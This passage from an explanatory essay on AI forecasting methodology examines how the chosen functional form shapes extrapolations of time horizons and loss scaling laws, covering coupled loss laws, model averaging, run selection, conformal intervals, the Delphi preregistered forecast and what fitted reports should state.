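| Doublings | Progress needed if d = 0.92 | Progress needed if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 20 |
| Infinitely many | 12.5 | Unlimited |

After four doublings, the progress needed differs by about 11% between the two values of d. Noise in the horizon measurements could easily hide this difference, and a one-off speed-up could produce the same pattern over a short record. At 20 doublings, one value of d requires half as much progress as the other, and only one of them ever leads to an infinite horizon.

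With the default settings of the model's public version, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter can change the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. With the settings that one of the model's developers prefers, exponential growth gives an automated coder in 2035. The model also accepts values of d above 1, which can delay the date indefinitely.

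The developers chose a value below 1 mainly on theoretical grounds. They expect that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. A trend can reach infinity in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. They add that this argument depends on how one interprets the horizon, and that some of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

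A system could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon, if success means finishing the task rather than doing better than a person. Suppose a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of ε per hour of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−εt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/ε hours. Halving ε doubles the horizon, but the horizon is infinite only if ε is zero. People make fatal mistakes too, so a system could outperform them without its own rate reaching zero.

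Even if the argument is right that growth will eventually accelerate, it gives little indication of when. Growth could stay exponential for years and accelerate only near the end, whereas a constant d below 1 makes each doubling easier than the last from the start. METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual acceleration but says there is little data on how strong it will be. The data were similarly uninformative when the four-trend reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The posterior for that date was hardly different from the prior.

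METR's simpler model leaves out d. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, doesn't use time horizons, and assumes no faster-than-exponential growth in them. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is in 2032, which depends mostly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly capability gains turn into automation. The model is easier to inspect, but its narrower range of dates is not evidence about d, because it fixes d's effect by assumption.

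### Additive and coupled loss laws

Sometimes the data do distinguish between forms. The Chinchilla law adds one term for network size and another for training text. As *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) points out, this assumes that size and data don't interact in their effect on the loss. For any law of this additive kind, whatever its exponents, the losses of four runs must satisfy

L(N₂, D₂) − L(N₂, D₁) − L(N₁, D₂) + L(N₁, D₁) = 0

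Extra text must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for a large network as for a small one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested the continuous version of this condition, that the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D equals zero. They estimated the derivative from the 404 published training runs of the Farseer grid, without assuming a loss law. It was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so extra text generally helped larger networks more.

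They propose a law with one more parameter, the coupling exponent k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

At k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On the main Farseer data, the fitted k was about 0.41. With the fit's rounded values, increasing the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.45 for a network with 100 million parameters and by 0.53 for one with a billion, whereas an additive law would predict the same drop for both.

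The table gives the average percentage error in predicted loss on held-out runs for the Farseer grid and Meta's grid of 134 runs.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, additive | Farseer, coupled | Meta, additive | Meta, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger networks | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

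The additive law explains over 99% of the variation within the fitted range on both grids, so a high R² did not reveal its errors beyond that range. The coupled law did better throughout, but in the last row, which contains only seven Farseer runs and three of Meta's, the improvement was large on one grid and negligible on the other. Extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the gains, since an earlier law with nine parameters usually did worse. Videau and colleagues note that the nine-parameter law may also be harder to fit.

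Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) independently found much the same in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They fitted both laws to their own smaller networks and used them to predict the losses of a network with 1.7 billion parameters. The typical error was 0.0056 with the coupled law and 0.0174 with the additive one, and k was again about 0.41. They caution that it is unclear whether such laws still hold at substantially larger scales.

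The original Chinchilla runs, where k was about 0.77, provide much weaker support. The coupled law predicted slightly better for more text but slightly worse for larger networks. Videau and colleagues suggest that training recipes explain part of the difference between datasets, because badly tuned runs can change the apparent interaction. The additive law may therefore be nearly right for some recipes and clearly wrong for others.

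These fits also show that an error bar computed within one form can greatly understate the uncertainty in a parameter. On the Farseer runs, the estimated irreducible loss was 0.45 with the additive law and 0.03 with the coupled one. Across refits to different subsets of the runs, these estimates varied by only about 0.01 and 0.02, respectively. Videau and colleagues do not interpret the 0.03 as evidence that the loss has no floor. A lower k makes the curve flatten more slowly, which can have a similar effect to a higher floor, and none of their runs is large enough to tell the two apart.

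Fitting k also changes the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters for large runs. The formula for the best ratio doesn't contain k, because raising the whole bracket to a power doesn't move its minimum, but fitting k changes the law's other parameters. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the additive law fitted to Farseer gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled law and two estimates made without a loss law give 20 to 40.

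That budget is almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main grid, so none of these figures deserves much confidence. The direction of the change also varies, since the coupled law's best ratio rises with compute on Meta's grid but falls on Farseer.

Whether a dataset can distinguish the two laws depends on which runs it contains. Suppose that every run uses c tokens per parameter and that α = β. The coupled law then becomes

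L = E + (A + B c^(−α))^k N^(−αk)

Only the product αk appears in the exponent, so an additive law with exponent αk fits exactly as well, however many runs there are. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) similarly concludes that adding a separate interaction term to a law makes its parameters harder to identify when all runs share the same tokens-per-parameter ratio.

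### Averaging and stacking

Model averaging weights each form's forecast by the probability of that form. With equal weights on the linear, quadratic and power-law trends, the average date for a 125-year horizon is December 2030. Adding the saturating trend with equal weight puts about a quarter of the probability on never reaching that horizon, so there is no longer an average date. The median still exists, but it moves from late 2030 to about late 2031 without any new data.

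The weights are also a problem, because a common method makes them proportional to the exponential of each form's predictive score. A difference of 6 points becomes a ratio of about 400 to 1, although the reanalysis describes the four trends as fitting equally well. A difference of 3 points becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1. The scores have sampling errors, so exponentiating them makes small, uncertain differences count as strong evidence.

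Analysts can also set the weights by judgement. In the reanalysis's example, an analyst who believes in faster-than-exponential growth weights the quadratic and the power law equally. Averaging their dates gives March 2030 for the 125-year horizon, nine months earlier than the average that includes the linear trend. This forecast is legitimate, but the nine-month difference comes from the analyst's belief, not from the measured horizons.

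Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting left-out results. It doesn't require any of the forms to be true, which is an advantage over weights that represent probabilities. It works well when the forms predict different values for checkable results. The additive and coupled loss laws do, and stacking on the larger held-out runs would give the coupled law most of the weight. The four horizon trends make nearly the same predictions for existing results, so very different weights would score almost equally well.

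Averaging gives some protection against choosing the wrong law. On the three runs in Meta's grid with larger networks and more text, an equal average of the additive and coupled laws would have had a maximum error of 2.9%, compared with 0.70% for the coupled law and 5.17% for the additive law. Before those runs finished, nobody could be sure which law would predict them better.

Averaging cannot include a form that nobody proposed. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so if the truth is outside that range, no choice of weights will reach it. For example, an average of additive loss laws is itself additive, so even a hundred of them with different exponents would still predict no interaction between network size and amount of text.

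### Sets of forms, theory and unknown errors

Analysts can avoid choosing weights by reporting each form's forecast separately, as the table of four trends does. This is more informative than a single averaged date because readers can see that the disagreement is about acceleration and ceilings. But the separate forecasts have no probabilities attached, and their range depends on which forms the analyst tried. Several versions of nearly the same curve will give similar forecasts even if they share a mistake.

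Theory can sometimes rule out candidate forms. Videau and colleagues considered adding an interaction term, G/(N^μ D^ν), to the additive law. To match the negative mixed derivative, G has to be negative. The term then makes the loss rise with network size in part of the range, which contradicts the expectation that larger networks, properly trained, do no worse. Ajroldi and colleagues rejected the term for the same reason. This use of theory is strong because the constraint applies throughout the range and rules out a specific formula.

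Theory often only helps choose among formulas that fit the data equally well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared nine formulas for one component of its loss law. It rejected a simpler law used for repeated data, whose error on held-out results was about 40% higher. The best few formulas were statistically indistinguishable, so it chose one that includes the simpler law as a special case and has exactly the required value at zero. This is a reasonable way to choose, but the other top formulas are just as compatible with the results, so forecasts should still be checked against them.

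Forecasters can also allow for errors they haven't identified. One of the AI Futures developers moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous version's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate. Forecasters have to judge how large this allowance should be, but leaving it out is harder to defend than including one.

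### When the form makes little difference

The choice of form matters least within the measured range, where all the curves have to pass close to the same results. It also matters less over short extrapolations than long ones. On the Farseer runs, the additive law's average error was under 2% when extrapolating to either larger networks or more text, which is accurate enough for some purposes even though the law is wrong.

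Some quantities barely depend on the form even when others do. If a different success curve lowered every system's horizon by a third, the doubling time would stay exactly the same. Similarly, METR argues that its long-run trend is robust because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The argument is weaker for estimates of recent acceleration, because the alternative curves mostly affect the newest systems. METR notes that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could also distort these estimates.

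The choice of form can also change the forecast without changing the decision. Suppose someone needs safeguards ready before AI systems can do month-long tasks. The three trends that keep growing give central dates between November 2027 and September 2028. If preparation takes two years and it is already late 2026, that person should start now under all three. Under the saturating trend, the safeguards may never be needed. The decision therefore depends on whether a ceiling is likely enough to justify waiting, and hardly at all on whether the trend is linear or quadratic.

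## Collecting and reporting data that can settle the parameters

Averaging over formulas describes uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. Reducing it requires new measurements, and a measurement that helps estimate one parameter may not help estimate another.

| What is uncertain | What to measure | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The irreducible loss | Runs over a wider range of compute | The curve has to flatten visibly before anyone can tell where it levels off |
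| The split between the network term and the data term | Runs far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters | The two terms change by different amounts |
| The noise level | The same setting with several seeds | The differences can't come from the formula |
| The top of an ability scale | Tasks that the best systems pass about half the time | Tasks that they nearly always pass carry little information |

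When all runs use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a loss law and its copy with the two terms swapped fit equally well. In the earlier example of such a pair, the predictions differ by about 0.05 for a run at ten times the usual ratio and by 0.09 at a hundred times. If the noise in a run is 0.02, one run at a hundred times the usual ratio is nearly conclusive.

A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise level. After five runs of one setting, the 95% interval for the noise level is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Running ten settings twice each narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate, provided the noise is the same in every setting, which it may not be. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reanalysed a published set of 324 runs in which 18 settings had repeats. The repeats typically differed by 0.027 in loss, but in three settings they differed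 by 0.17 to 0.36.

*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, trains every model five times and calculates losses from the averaged predictions. This reduces the noise, but the averaged result alone doesn't show how large the noise was. The reported loss is also that of five models combined, which is usually lower than a single model's.

The standard error formula given earlier can be used to work out how many hard tasks an evaluator needs to estimate a time horizon. With a slope of 0.9, the evaluator needs about 40 independent tasks near that length to locate the horizon to within a factor of two either way, and about 115 to locate it to within a factor of 1.5. At a horizon of 16 hours, timing one skilled person on each of the 40 tasks would take 640 hours.

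### Repeating a run or extending the range

Suppose that the irreducible loss is known, so that the logarithm of the remaining loss is a straight line in x, the base-10 logarithm of compute. If each result has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of the fitted slope is

Var(slope) = σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

A researcher has four runs, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the smallest compute, so x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares three ways of adding to these runs, with extra compute given in multiples of the smallest run's compute.

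| Runs added | Σ(x − x̄)² | Standard error of slope | Standard error of the line at 1,000,000× | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.45σ | 2.07σ | 0 |
| All four again | 10 | 0.32σ | 1.47σ | 1,111 |
| One at 10,000× | 10 | 0.32σ | 1.34σ | 10,000 |
| One at 0.1× | 10 | 0.32σ | 1.64σ | 0.1 |

Adding one run beyond either end of the range improves the slope estimate as much as repeating all four runs. The run above the range uses nine times as much compute as the four repeats and improves the forecast only slightly more than they do. The run below it, at 0.1×, takes almost no compute, but very small networks often don't follow the same law.

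If the line is straight, this calculation favors repeating the small runs when compute is limited. Repeating them can't test whether the line stays straight at larger scales, though. A larger run can, and it also shortens the extrapolation.

### Advice from a thousand fitted laws

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested such choices on existing models. They collected losses from 485 language models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each law, they left out the largest model size, fitted the standard loss law to the smaller models, and compared its prediction with the largest model's losses over the last 70% of training.

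They call five models a safe bet and say the models can be small. Larger models usually give better predictions, but one unlucky run can spoil a fit, and leaving out models in turn did not identify the bad run. They therefore recommend using extra compute to train more sizes rather than repeat the same size. That is reasonable for forecasting, but it leaves the noise level unknown. McLeish and colleagues' refits to five networks showed that the five-model rule also has limits.

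Their clearest finding is that fits predicted much better when they included losses from intermediate checkpoints as well as final losses. Checkpoints from the very beginning of training are an exception, because losses there are erratic. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced the prediction error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

Using losses from intermediate checkpoints introduces the learning-rate bias that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in Kaplan's work. Choshen and colleagues accept that this practice is unprincipled but defend it by its results. Bryant and Liu avoid the problem in most of their experiments by holding the learning rate constant for most of a run and branching off short stretches in which it falls, so that one long run gives several proper final losses.

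The typical error in the best cases was about 4%. Choshen and colleagues consider this good enough, since published modelling changes usually alter the loss by 4% to 50%, and repeats of the same model can differ by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the large model will only match the best smaller one gave errors of about 18%. But an error of 4% is too large for estimating how much compute a new method would save, because a gap of that size in predicted loss can correspond to a hundredfold difference in compute.

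Two options take less compute than training five models. One is to train the target model for about 30% of its planned length and extrapolate. The other is to train a single smaller model and reuse the network term from a different family. The second method predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one, but missed the largest OPT model by 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters.

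### Choosing each run for its effect on the forecast

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, let an algorithm choose the runs one at a time. The researcher supplies a formula, a list of possible runs with their costs, and the large-scale settings to forecast. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Carry out the cheapest runs on the list, 2.5 for every parameter in the formula.
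2. Fit the formula from many starting points. Keep the distinct good fits, each with a weight and an estimate of its own uncertainty.
3. Calculate the variance of the forecast, which is the average variance within each fit plus the disagreement between fits.
4. For every remaining run, calculate how much its result should reduce that variance on average.
5. Divide each reduction by the run's cost raised to a power, which Li and colleagues set to 0.4.
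6. Carry out the affordable run with the highest score, add its result to the data, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Counting the disagreement between fits matters when the data allow several explanations, as with the two swapped loss laws. A run far from the usual ratio would score well because the two laws predict different losses for it. Classical experimental design usually starts from one best fit, so it would miss the value of such a run.

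With only one good fit and one setting to forecast, the expected reduction in step 4 is

Cov²/(σ² + Var)

Cov is the covariance between the forecast and the prediction for the candidate run, and Var is the variance of that prediction. The table applies the formula to the earlier three-run example, with runs at 1×, 10× and 100×, an unknown irreducible loss and a forecast at 1,000,000×. It includes repeat runs as candidates, although Li and colleagues allow each setting only once.

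| Next run | Reduction in variance | Standard error afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0σ | – |
| Repeat 1× | 0.3σ² | 5.0σ | 0.3 |
| Repeat 10× | 5.8σ² | 4.4σ | 2.3 |
| Repeat 100× | 6.4σ² | 4.3σ | 1.0 |
| New run at 1,000× | 20.3σ² | 2.2σ | 1.3 |
| New run at 0.1× | 19.5σ² | 2.3σ | 49 |

The run at 1,000× is best if cost is ignored. Once cost is included, repeating the 10× run is better, and a run at 0.1× is best of all. This last result reflects a weakness of the approach, which assumes the formula is exactly right at every scale and so favours very small networks, where the formula is least trustworthy. Someone has to decide which runs belong on the list, because the algorithm can't.

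Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on 65 scaling laws from eight kinds of study. They report that it outperformed classical designs and, with about 10% of the training budget, often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the runs. In a study of learning rates and batch sizes, 1% was enough to find settings with a low loss. Some of this saving was possible because the original studies had many runs per parameter. The learning-rate and batch-size study had 2,702 runs for laws with about 20 parameters on average. For two of the eight kinds of study, in which each run used roughly the same share of the budget, they measured accuracy at 20% to 50% of the budget instead.

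### An interval for the next result

A bootstrap band around a fitted curve shows how uncertain the curve is. The next run will not land exactly on the curve, because it has noise of its own. For a straight line, the two variances at a point x are

Curve: σ²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Next result: the same, plus σ²

With 100 runs, the standard error of the fitted line in the middle of the range is 0.1σ, so a 95% band for the line would contain only about 15% of new results there. Far outside the range, the standard errors for the line and for a new result are almost the same, for example 5.0σ and 5.1σ. Comparing two training methods requires the interval for the line, while predicting the loss of one planned run requires the wider interval for a new result.

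Both formulas assume that the fitted form is right. Conformal prediction drops this assumption and builds the interval from the fit's errors on held-out results. It assumes instead that those errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the next error is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 19 past errors, for example, the next has a 90% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest.

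Ordinary held-out runs come from inside the measured range, so their errors are weak evidence of how large extrapolation errors will be. Bryant and Liu therefore collect errors from small extrapolations within the data. They sort the runs by compute, or whichever variable they want to extrapolate, fit the law to the lowest 40%, and record the error in the logarithm of the loss for every run above the cut. They repeat this, raising the cut in steps of 5%, until it passes 85%. The final 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of the collected errors.

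This is clearly better than a bootstrap band, but exchangeability is still doubtful. A hundred runs would give 375 errors, all from the same 60 runs, so the errors are far from independent. Most of them also come from predictions over short distances. If the runs are evenly spaced over four orders of magnitude of compute, the typical distance from the cut to the predicted run is a factor of about 7, and the longest is about 250. Errors usually grow with distance, so an interval built this way is likely to be too narrow for a forecast 300 times past the data. However, the fits that produced the errors used fewer runs than the final fit, which tends to widen the interval.

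In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measured coverage in a simulation based on Pythia. Beyond the calibration range, nominal 95% intervals from least squares had 61% joint coverage, while conformal intervals with a 90% target reached 89.7%. If joint coverage means that all the held-out results fall inside their intervals at once, part of the least-squares shortfall is unsurprising, because ten independent 95% intervals would all succeed only 60% of the time. A simulation can't show whether the errors of real training runs are exchangeable.

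### The Delphi forecast

A forecast published before the result exists is a harder test than any held-out set, because nobody can adjust the curve afterwards. In the best-known example, the Delphi forecast by the Marin community and the research group Open Athena came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss.

According to Marin Community, the team had also fixed a single recipe for turning a compute budget into a network configuration, with a rule for adjusting the learning rate to the length of training. The predicted run used 10^23 FLOPs, 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The smallest budget in the suite was 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. The extrapolation was 300-fold, so the largest budget in the fit was about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 100 times the smallest.

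Delphi's result needn't have been luck. The three-run example also covers a factor of 100, and a forecast as far out as Delphi's would have a standard error of about four times the noise. If Delphi's curve has a similar shape, an error of 0.2% is typical when the loss at each budget is accurate to about 0.05%. That accuracy seems achievable with a fixed recipe and several network sizes at each budget.

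However, the published description gives the error without a prediction interval. The team has released held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs with several seeds, which should let others check how the error grows with extrapolation distance and how much of it is noise. The forecast's accuracy applies only to loss under this recipe. The Delphi models' benchmark accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, which is above the largest budget in the fit. Forecasts of benchmark accuracy therefore have to take the relation between loss-like measures and accuracy from other developers' models.

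The Marin team later repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and a preregistered loss of 2.252. The final loss was better (lower) than predicted, but this is still a prediction error, and its size matters more than its direction when testing the fit.

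### Laboratories and outside forecasters

A commercial laboratory, like the Delphi team, can choose the size, data and seed of every run, but its choices can be poor. Czech and colleagues filtered the Chinchilla runs for quality, removing, among others, those centred too far from the best network size. This reduced their estimate of the compute that the parabola method would waste at Gopher's budget from 37.9% to 12.5%.

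Outside forecasters can only use the systems that companies release. They often don't know the training compute, and the recipe changes from one system to the next. Bryant and Liu note that the constants in a scaling law depend on the architecture, the training data and the recipe, so a curve fitted to different companies' systems mixes several laws. Outside forecasters also can't have a system trained with last year's algorithms and next year's compute to separate the effects of the two.

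Trends fitted through record-holders have a further bias. If five equally able systems are each measured with noise of standard deviation σ, the best score is on average 1.16σ too high. If one system competes in the early years and five compete later, noise alone makes the trend look steeper.

Outsiders do control the tests, so they can write harder tasks before systems need them, keep the harness and scoring rule constant, and run more attempts on tasks that a system sometimes passes. They can also retest old models that are still available, which makes the early part of a trend more reliable at little expense. Models of several sizes that are released together and trained with the same recipe are especially useful because they come closest to a designed experiment. Outsiders can also register a forecast before the next release, which takes little effort.

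### What to report

Unpublished losses and rounded estimates both made the Chinchilla fit harder to check. A report of a fit should state:

- every run or system with its size, training tokens or date, and result, including those left out of the fit and why
- what stayed the same across runs, such as the data mixture, learning-rate schedule, harness and way of counting parameters
- the noise level, and how many seeds or attempts it comes from
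- the formula, fitting loss, optimiser, starting points and stopping rule
- unrounded estimates and the correlations between them
- whether each interval is for the curve or for the next result, what the analysts resampled, and which parameters they held fixed
- the range of the data and how far beyond it each forecast goes
- forecasts from other curves that fit about as well, with certified ranges like those of Mlodozeniec and Frei where the formula is simple enough
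- which results tested the forecast, and whether the analysts had seen them when they chose the formula
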